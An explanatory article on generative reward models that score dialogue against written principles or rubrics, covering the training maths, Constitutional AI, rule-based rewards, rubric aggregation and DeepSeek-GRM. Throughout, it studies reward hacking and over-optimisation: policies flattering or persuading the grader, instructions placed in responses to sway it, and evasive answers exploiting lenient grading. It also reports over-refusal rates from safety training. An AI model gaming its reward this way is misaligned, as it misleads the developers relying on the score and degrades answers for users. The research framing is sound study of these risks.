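# Generative reward models that grade dialogue against written principles, and the risk of over-optimising against them

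## Reward models, reinforcement learning and over-optimisation

A generative reward model is a language model that grades the output of another language model. It reads a response, writes a short assessment of how well the response meets a set of written principles, and gives a score or a preference. Developers use the score to train the second model, which learns over thousands or millions of graded responses to produce more of whatever scores well. The method suits dialogue, where people can often describe a good answer but cannot write a program that checks for one. Its well-known weakness is that the score is only a proxy for quality, so a model trained hard enough against it can end up with higher scores and worse answers.

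### Why a grader is needed

After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large model at this stage completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar. Later training teaches the model to answer questions, partly by imitating example answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes responses with high rewards more likely.

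For some tasks, a few lines of code can supply the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes training a reasoning model on maths problems by comparing its final answer with a known one, and on programming problems by running its code against test cases.

Hardly any conversation has a correct answer to check a reply against. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. A reader may well prefer one, but no program can establish that the preference is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the difficulty formally. A reinforcement learning problem has a state, a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and a reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next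 token (a word or part of one), and the result is the same text with that token added. Only the reward is missing, so developers have to build a grader from data to supply it.

Training against a grader runs in a loop. The model under training, known as the policy, receives a batch of prompts and writes several responses to each. The grader scores every response. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that scored above some baseline more likely and the rest less likely, and the loop repeats with the changed policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of DeepSeek's reasoning models, trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of more than five million scored responses. Those scores came from rules, but the update works the same way with a learned grader. Because the update depends only on the score, it reinforces a response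 that scored well through a grader's mistake as much as a good response with the same score.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The older kind of grader is the scalar reward model, which outputs a single number and no written reasoning. Developers usually make one from an ordinary language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that produces one value. The training data consists mostly of comparisons, in which somebody reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To get from comparisons to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that response A beats response B given their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

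$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person would prefer A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the response the person chose. This loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, in which case training adjusts the scores much more. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability, since only the difference enters the formula. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

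The comparisons used to train a reward model need not come from humans. For the helpfulness grader in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of responses four times, in random order because position can affect the judgment. The company averaged the four judgments, kept only pairs with a clear gap, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the data set. It then trained a scalar reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs, so the reward already depended indirectly on a language model's judgment.

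A generative reward model removes that step by writing its grade as text, from which a program reads the score or preference. Lambert reprints an early example, a prompt written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs a model to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, explain itself briefly, and then print its verdict in a fixed format. This is pairwise grading. Generative reward models can also score a single response, which is called pointwise grading.

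Suppose a customer writes about a late refund and a damaged parcel, and a principle says "respond to every concern the user raises". A generative grader's pointwise verdict might read: "The response explains the refund deadline correctly but never mentions the damaged parcel, so one of the user's two concerns goes unanswered. Score: 5 out of 10." A scalar reward model might penalise the same omission, but its output would be a single number, so nobody could tell that it had. Developers can also change what a generative grader rewards by editing the principle, whereas a scalar model would normally need new comparisons and retraining. However, writing out the assessment takes more computation. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that it usually makes generative graders slower, which matters when a training run calls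 the grader millions of times.

### From scores to a changed model

A raw score is a poor training signal because prompts differ in difficulty. A score of seven out of ten may be the best possible on one prompt, while a lazy answer could earn it on another. The optimiser therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of the early 2020s, gets its baseline from an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses less compute and appears in many of the experiments on written-principle graders.

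GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and lets them serve as each other's baseline. If the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage of a response with reward $r_i$, meaning how much better than its siblings it did, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. A clipping rule taken from PPO discourages large changes in a single update. Four responses with scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so their advantages are roughly 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

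If the scores are instead 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, the advantages are exactly the same, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a gap of a tenth of a point as much weight as a gap of two points. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts whose responses score nearly alike, and mentions a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The bias seems more serious with a learned grader than with a rule-based reward, because a difference of a tenth of a point may be only grading noise, and the policy will train on it at full strength.

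Most recipes also tie the policy to its starting point. They do so with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is the average, over responses the policy itself writes, of the difference in log-probability:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

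The training objective becomes the reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become four times as likely as the reference to write a certain response, that response contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, to the average. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the response needs an extra 0.14 of reward to offset the penalty. The reason for the penalty is that a grader is most trustworthy on text like its training data, and the starting model writes roughly that kind of text.

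The strength of the penalty varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference moved as the policy changed. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for training models to do mathematics with tools, dropped the penalty to encourage exploration. Dropping it is easier to defend when a program checks the answers. When the reward comes from a learned grader, a weaker penalty means the grader has to judge increasingly unusual text correctly.

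Optimising against a grader does not require training. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the grader picks the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares this method with reinforcement learning, using the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model. The divergence is about 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and only 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence for a similar gain in score, which is a reason not to treat KL divergence as a universal measure of how strongly a grader has been optimised against. Researchers still like best-of-n because it tests a grader under optimisation pressure and requires only some sampling.

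### Proxy reward, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, but developers want responses that help the user, tell the truth and respect the principles as their authors meant them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) models this gap mathematically by assuming an unobserved "gold" reward that encodes human preferences. Training uses only the proxy, which is fitted to a finite number of comparisons.

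Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward have stopped improving responses. Gao and colleagues observed this in an experiment where a large reward model stood in for human judges. True quality first rose with the proxy reward and later fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which is easily confused with it. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on fresh ones, judged by the same measure. An over-optimised policy may score very well on fresh prompts too, because it has become better at earning the proxy reward. The problem is that the proxy reward is a flawed measure. Testing on held-out prompts will not expose this if the same grader marks them.

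Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader or its rules. Researchers do not agree on a more precise definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal one, which calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that hardly any proxy qualifies. If every possible policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so useless for training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking when optimising the proxy has left it with a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation.

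Over-optimisation and reward hacking are often used as synonyms, but over-optimisation describes a training run and reward hacking describes what a policy does. Either can occur without the other. If a grader scores compliments highly, a policy might learn in its first hundred steps to open every answer with one, while its answers improve in all other respects. This policy is hacking the reward, but the run is not yet over-optimised. Conversely, many small grading errors can lower quality without the policy using any identifiable trick. A policy that improves a lot and then loses half of that gain is also over-optimised, but it does not meet the definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies* because it still beats its starting point.

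DeepSeek's experience shows how easily the terms "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" are blurred. When the company trained against its helpfulness grader, the reward rose while performance on the programming contest site Codeforces fell. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this reward hacking. Strictly, the diverging curves are evidence of over-optimisation, and even that needs a caveat, because the helpfulness grader learned only from non-reasoning questions and was not built to protect coding skill. The company does not identify which bias in the grader the policy had exploited. To limit the problem, it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

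### When the grader is a language model

All of this applies to any learned grader. The first further question about one that reads principles and reasons in prose is whether the policy can persuade it to give an undeservedly high score. The grader's prompt contains the response as well as the principles. Developers have trained the grader to follow instructions in text, so instructions in the response could influence its verdict, as could a confident statement that the response meets every requirement. The MT-Bench prompt tells the model not to let the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants affect its verdict, so its designers evidently expected that features unrelated to quality could influence a language model.

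A grader can also misread a rule. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that written criteria carry the ambiguity of natural language and that their wording and format can change the scores. "Be concise" might mean "leave out padding" to its author and "prefer the shorter answer" to the grader. Because the grader applies its reading consistently over millions of responses, the policy learns that reading instead of what the author meant.

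The grader and the policy may also be wrong about the same things, for example because they come from the same family of models. DeepSeek-V3, which judged the helpfulness pairs for DeepSeek-R1, was trained from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues report that a model's skill as a generative grader correlates closely with its reasoning ability, at least in maths and coding, which suggests that a grader will be least reliable on questions it could not answer. If the policy cannot answer those questions either, the grader will miss its mistakes and give full marks to fluent answers that are false.

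## How written principles are turned into a score

In early work, a language model applied the written rules once, to label the training data for an ordinary scalar reward model. More recent methods give the grader the rules every time it scores a response during training, which keeps more of the rules' detail.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One is to choose the less harmful of two responses, favouring what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.

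The researchers showed a language model a conversation, two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and one randomly chosen principle. They took the probabilities the model gave to answering A and B, and divided each by their sum to get a label. Probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, for example, would become labels of 0.75 and 0.25. These soft labels record how close the decision was, and they worked much better than labels that record only the winner.

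The team produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a scalar reward model on both sets. That model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The principles were not part of its input, so changing one would have required new labels and retraining.

When the labelling model reasoned in writing first, it usually committed to one option and gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the labels to between 40 and 60 per cent. Policies trained for too long also over-optimised, becoming overly harsh or telling most users who sent provocative prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to improve the responses, though they judged this only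 informally.

### Rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Their method uses a language model to apply more specific rules, such as that a refusal should contain a short apology and should not criticise the user.

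The researchers split their policy into propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology". For each proposition, a grader received instructions and a few examples, and could answer only yes or no. The probability of "yes" became a number $\phi_i$. The total reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ adds these numbers, with weights $w_i$, to the score from a scalar reward model trained only on helpfulness:

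$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

To find the weights, the team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the policy should refuse, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The rules determined their correct order. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimised $\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$, which reaches zero once the better response scores at least one point higher. With only about 20 weights per type of request, the fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

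In a human evaluation, 97.3 per cent of the resulting policy's responses were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97.0 per cent of safe requests without refusing. A policy trained on human safety labels scored 100 per cent on safety but refused about 15 per cent of the safe requests. The rules therefore gave a better balance between avoiding disallowed content and answering safe requests. They also needed a capable grader, since accuracy on 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand rose from 44 per cent for the smallest grader to 94 per cent for the largest.

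Mu and colleagues also explain that they did not train a scalar model on the rules because its training comparisons would have to cover every rule in the right balance. Their first run with human labels produced a policy that refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few examples of annotators marking down needless refusals. Putting the rules directly into the reward avoids that problem, but the grader then has to check every proposition for every response.

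### Fixed principles and prompt-specific rubrics

Anthropic's principles applied to every harmlessness comparison, and OpenAI's rules applied to broad types of request. A rubric is narrower and lists criteria for a single prompt. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior distribution over possible criteria, and a rubric as the result of conditioning that distribution on the prompt. For example, "give safe medical advice" is a principle, while "recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours" is a rubric criterion. Even a grader that could not have worked out the dose can check whether a response states it.

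The drawback is that somebody has to write a rubric for every prompt. Researchers can draft a constitution, and Bai and colleagues admit they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. A stronger model can also write the rubrics, and some graders write their own criteria before scoring.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used two OpenAI models to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts. They set four requirements:

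- The rubric should draw on expert knowledge.
- It should cover several aspects of quality, including likely mistakes.
- It should give more weight to the criteria that matter more.
- A grader should be able to check each criterion without outside knowledge.

To supply the expert knowledge, they showed the rubric-writing model a reference answer.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. Training with rubrics written by a model that had access to reference answers led to a score of 35.9 per cent, and physicians' rubrics led to 34.8. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers led to 32.0, about the same as having the grader compare each response with a reference answer and rate it from 1 to 10 (31.7). A rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer led to 23.9. Where a rubric's knowledge came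 from seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

There was less support for the requirements on weights and likely mistakes. In another set of runs, full rubrics gave 37.2 per cent and rubrics with only the essential criteria gave 34.9, so broad coverage helped. But removing the criteria about mistakes did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at writing criteria about mistakes because this requires anticipating how a policy will fail.

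### Changing the principle at grading time

Prompt-specific rubrics are precise, but a developer who wants shorter answers everywhere would have to revise thousands of them. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead trained a grader to follow whatever principle appears in its input. The grader receives a principle, a prompt and a list of candidate responses. It reasons in writing, then scores and ranks all the responses. This listwise grading suits GRPO because one call can score a whole group of responses.

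The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 to train the grader and kept 50 to test whether it could apply principles that were not in its training data. When they removed the principles from both training and grading, accuracy on their own benchmark fell from 81.9 to 67.4 per cent. Principles worded with explicit priorities and structured rules generally worked better.

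As a practical test, Yu and colleagues used one new safety principle to instruct the grader to reward refusals of harmful requests, penalise refusals of harmless ones, and prefer gentle refusals that offer an alternative. They then trained Qwen3-8B with this principle and 2,000 prompts, but no preference data. The model refused slightly fewer safe prompts than before, still refused most unsafe ones, and more often gave a kind explanation or suggested an alternative. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one principle and one trained model, and a language model judged the overall quality of the text.

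Developers can change a rule in a grader like this by editing a sentence, while OpenAI's method requires them to write a new classification prompt and refit a few weights. In all these methods, the policy needs further training before its behaviour changes.

### From verdicts to one number

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the verdicts on a rubric's criteria have to be combined. In explicit aggregation, as Gunjal and colleagues call it, the grader judges each criterion separately and a program computes a weighted average. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one score from 1 to 10.

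Implicit aggregation did best overall in their experiments. It beat the plain rating by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure may be inflated because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the responses in both training and evaluation, so part of the gain could come from the policy learning what that grader scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is a cleaner test because its questions have known answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

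Explicit aggregation lets developers see which criteria a response met and adjust the weights. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers can turn verdicts on single criteria into an overall score or a preference between two responses, but cannot tell from a preference alone which criteria either response met.

A rubric can also contain criteria with negative weights, which describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both kinds. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

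$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns points for each good property it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing these points by the total available keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

For the customer with a late refund and a damaged parcel, a rubric might give +5 for explaining the refund deadline, +3 for dealing with the parcel, and −4 for promising compensation that the company does not offer. The absolute weights add up to 12. A reply that explains only the deadline and makes no false promise scores (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. Adding the false promise lowers this to 5/12 = 0.42. A blank reply also makes no false promise, so it scores 4/12 = 0.33.

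Under GRPO, only the differences in score between replies to the same prompt matter, so that last, odd-looking score matters only in comparison with the others. A reply that deals only with the parcel and makes the false promise gets 3/12 = 0.25, less than the blank reply. If the policy makes false promises often enough, training could push it towards giving blank replies.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, divides by the positive weights only and lets a confirmed fault cancel all credit from the rubric. The table applies both formulas to the refund example but omits the separate rewards that *V-Rubrics* gives for a correct final answer and for format.

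| Reply | Credit for avoiding the fault | Fault cancels all credit |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline and parcel, no false promise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deadline only, no false promise | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Deadline only, false promise | 0.42 | 0 |
| Parcel only, false promise | 0.25 | 0 |
| Blank | 0.33 | 0 |

With the veto, saying nothing scores the same as a flawed attempt, instead of higher. The veto also makes the grader's mistakes more harmful, because a single fault found in error cancels all of the reply's credit.

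The wording of a fault has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased faults positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", and gave them a positive weight. Their published examples are less consistent. One medical criterion reads "does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast, so a positive weight would reward leaving the risks out. In a science criterion, the answer "must not" make a certain assumption, but the weight is −1, which would penalise a correct answer. A grader might mark such criteria by their intended meaning, but the score calculation cannot correct the mismatch.

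Another limitation of adding up points is that different sets of verdicts can produce the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. If the false promise carried a penalty of 2 points instead of 4, a response that explained the deadline and made the promise would score 5/10, the same as one that dealt only with the parcel and made no promise. Their alternative borrows a statistical model from educational testing, which treats the verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality and accounts for how well each criterion separates better responses from worse ones. On hard criteria in medicine and science, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO.

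### Binary and graded criteria

The formula also works with partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has the grader give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. A reply that apologises for the damaged parcel but offers no solution could earn 1.5 of the 3 points. Partial credit can separate responses that a yes-or-no check would score the same, if the grader uses the levels sensibly.

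Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three inexpensive language models with human labels on nine data sets. On the two with yes-or-no criteria, the models agreed with people 70 to 80 per cent of the time. On the seven with mostly graded criteria, exact agreement ranged from 14 to 72 per cent. These ranges are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and chance agreement falls as the number of levels rises. On learners' essays, people put 36 per cent of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the models put more than about 4 per cent there. GRPO would cancel out strictness that applied equally to every response, but a grader that hardly ever uses the top levels will rarely reward an improvement from good to excellent.

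### One call or many

A grader can check each criterion in a separate call or the whole rubric in one call. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, uses separate calls to reduce halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. A single call can also return a separate verdict for each criterion, so it does not require implicit aggregation.

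Rao and Callison-Burch compared grading each criterion in a separate call with grading all of them in one call. Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the grader writes about each criterion either way, and that text accounts for much of the cost. Accuracy differed clearly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, with separate calls better in two and worse in two. Individual verdicts were less stable. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 24 per cent changed between the two modes, though some of that was randomness, since two identical runs disagreed on 11 of 82 verdicts in a spot check.

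*MatrixReward* (2026) trained a policy using a grader that compares pairs of responses on each criterion. When the grader judged each criterion in a separate call, the policy averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks. When it judged all the criteria for a pair in one call, the policy averaged 62.2 and the grader used 74 per cent fewer tokens. For most training runs, that saving probably matters more than the 0.8-point drop.

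### Sampled and expected scores

A grader's written score doesn't show how probable the other scores were. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, a grader gives response A a 60 per cent probability of scoring 4 and a 40 per cent probability of scoring 5, and gives response B a 60 per cent probability of scoring 4 and a 40 per cent probability of scoring 2. Taking the most likely score gives both a 4, so comparing them would provide no training signal for GRPO. Sampling a score from these probabilities would separate the responses only some of the time and add noise. The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, is 4.4 for A and 3.2 for B.

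For yes-or-no criteria, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the equivalent calculation, dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". These values can replace the ones and zeros in the rubric formula. If the grader gives 0.9 for the deadline, 0.3 for the parcel and 0.2 for the false promise, the reward is (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.8)/12, or about 0.72.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the expected score predicted human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. The benefit was smaller when the grader wrote an explanation before scoring. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored one response at a time, using expected scores raised accuracy from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent without an explanation, but only from 69.6 to 72.7 per cent with one. As in Constitutional AI,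 the written reasoning had concentrated nearly all the probability on one answer.

Reasoning can still help graders. RewardAnything, which was trained to reason about principles, lost 8 points of accuracy on its own benchmark when Yu and colleagues turned the reasoning off. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used existing models and asked for brief explanations.

Expected scores require access to the grader's token probabilities, which some commercial services limit. They also rarely produce exact ties, so GRPO can magnify tiny differences in the grader's confidence.

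## How a language model is trained to grade from principles

RewardAnything learned to apply principles that its developers supplied. A general-purpose grader may get requests for which nobody has written suitable principles, so it may have to write its own. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a grader trained to do this. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes principles that suit the case, writes a critique of the responses, and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

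### Do self-written principles help?

Before training the grader, the researchers tested whether principles improve grading. They used two existing models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2-27B, and two sets of examples in which the better response is known. Chat Hard contains tricky chat comparisons, and IFEval contains prompts with checkable instructions. Each model graded without principles, with principles it wrote itself, and with a filtered set of principles. To make the filtered set, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and grade each example four times, then kept the principles that led to correct grades.

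| Grader | Principles | Chat Hard (% correct) | IFEval (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles raised Gemma's score on Chat Hard but slightly lowered the other three results. Filtered principles improved all four results. Liu and colleagues concluded that good principles improve grading and that a model needs training to write them.

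The filtered results are probably too favourable, though. The filter used the correct answers to the test examples, so a principle that survived may have worked partly as a hint about which response should win. Gemma's filtered principles also came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so the rise from 64.0 to 68.0 combines the effect of filtering with the effect of using a stronger model to write the principles.

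### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has the grader generate principles as part of its output. It needs only examples in which the best response (or the right score for a single response) is already known, so nobody has to write principles or critiques for the grader to imitate.

Training starts with rejective fine-tuning. An existing model grades each example several times, writing new principles and a new critique each time. The researchers discard every grading that fails to put the best response strictly first. They also discard examples that the model gets right every time, since these are too easy to teach it much. The grader then learns to imitate the remaining gradings.

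Some examples are so hard that the model rarely or never grades them correctly. The researchers therefore also used hinted sampling, in which the prompt names the best response. The model graded each example once with this hint, and the researchers kept the result if it was correct. But a model given the answer has less need to work it out, and Liu and colleagues found that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

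Reinforcement learning follows, with the grader now in the position of the model under training. For each example it writes several complete gradings, and each grading $i$ receives the reward

$$\hat r_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the known best response has the highest score, with no tie} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When there is only one response, the grader earns +1 for giving exactly the known score. Suppose there are three replies to the customer with the late refund, and the second is best. Scores of 5, 8 and 7 earn +1, as do 1, 10 and 2. Scores of 5, 8 and 8 earn −1 because the best reply is tied. The reward trains the grader to identify the best reply, but not to judge how much better it is or to rank the others. That could be a weakness when the grader is later used to train a policy, because GRPO uses every score in a group.

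The grader itself also learns through GRPO, so it learns nothing from an example if its gradings are all right or all wrong. The researchers gave no reward for correct formatting and instead relied on a stronger KL penalty to preserve the format and prevent severe biases.

Accuracy averaged over four benchmark scores was 68.8 per cent after rejective fine-tuning and 69.9 after reinforcement learning. A version that did not write principles reached 67.5. Even without the selected gradings from the first stage, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.1 to 68.7. In that stage, removing the hinted gradings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4, which fits the observation about shortcuts.

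### Voting and the meta reward model

A grader that writes its own principles may write different ones each time. Liu and colleagues made use of this by sampling $k$ gradings of the same responses and adding up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in grading $j$. Suppose responses A and B score 8 and 5 in a grading focused on completeness, 6 and 6 in one focused on tone, and 5 and 7 in one focused on brevity. A wins by 19 to 18, although a single grading could have produced a tie or a win for B. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since 32 gradings on a ten-point scale give totals between 32 and 320. The researchers shuffled the responses before each grading so that position effects would tend to cancel out.

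Some of the sampled principles and critiques will be poor, so the researchers trained a meta reward model to filter them. This is a scalar model that estimates whether a grading's verdict is correct. Its training data included gradings by DeepSeek-GRM itself, labelled right or wrong according to the known best response. In the main experiments, only the half of the gradings that the meta reward model rated highest counted towards the totals.

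| Grader | 1 grading | 8 gradings | 32 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language-model judge | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| After rejective fine-tuning | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| With the meta reward model | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

All figures are average accuracy in per cent, and all the graders started from Gemma-2-27B. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference with one sampled grading but added 1.3 points with eight, so it seems to have made the gradings more useful when combined. Varied principles were important for this, since eight gradings without principles reached only 68.0.

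The table somewhat overstates the benefit of voting because its baseline, a single sampled grading, is weakened by the randomness of sampling. When DeepSeek-GRM always chose the most probable next token, one grading reached 69.9. Voting over 32 gradings improved on that by 1.1 points, or by 2.9 when the meta reward model filtered them. Filtering was more efficient than adding votes, since eight filtered gradings beat 32 unfiltered ones. Using only the grading that the meta reward model rated highest out of 32 gave 71.5, less than voting with the filter, so the meta reward model was more useful for removing bad gradings than for finding the best one.

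On one benchmark, RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter grader roughly matched a single grading by a 671-billion-parameter model. However, grading each set of responses 32 times would take a lot of computation in a training run that already needs millions of scores. The experiments also used fixed responses, whereas a policy in training would adapt to whatever the grader rewards. Liu and colleagues left reinforcement learning against the grader to future work.

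### Principles written after reading the response

DeepSeek-GRM reads the responses before it writes its principles, so it can add a criterion that nobody would have anticipated from the prompt, such as a check on an odd claim in one response. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (ICML 2026) finds that a grader tends to adjust its standards in favour of a response it has just read, a serious flaw that the paper calls principle drift. The policy then learns to write flashy or evasive answers that exploit this leniency.

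In the refund example, suppose one reply explains the deadline warmly but ignores the damaged parcel. After reading it, a grader might decide that a good reply should be warm and clear about dates, and give this one a 9. It might judge a plainer reply that deals with both problems by stricter criteria for tone, and give that one a 7. Each score would look reasonable given the principles behind it, but the policy would learn to ignore the parcel. This risk is probably greatest when the grader scores each response in a separate call. If it reads all the responses together, as DeepSeek-GRM can, its principles may still favour one response, but the same principles apply to all of them.

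The remedy is to write the principles from the question alone. With $Q$ for the question, $P$ for the principles, $R$ for the response, $J$ for the written judgment and $r$ for the score, grading becomes two steps:

$$P \sim p(P \mid Q), \qquad (J, r) \sim p(J, r \mid Q, P, R)$$

The project's page, *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, expresses the intended property as $I(P;R \mid Q)=0$, meaning that once the question is known, the principles carry no information about the particular response. The grader can therefore write one set of principles per prompt and reuse it for every response in a GRPO group, which saves writing 15 sets when the group has 16 responses.

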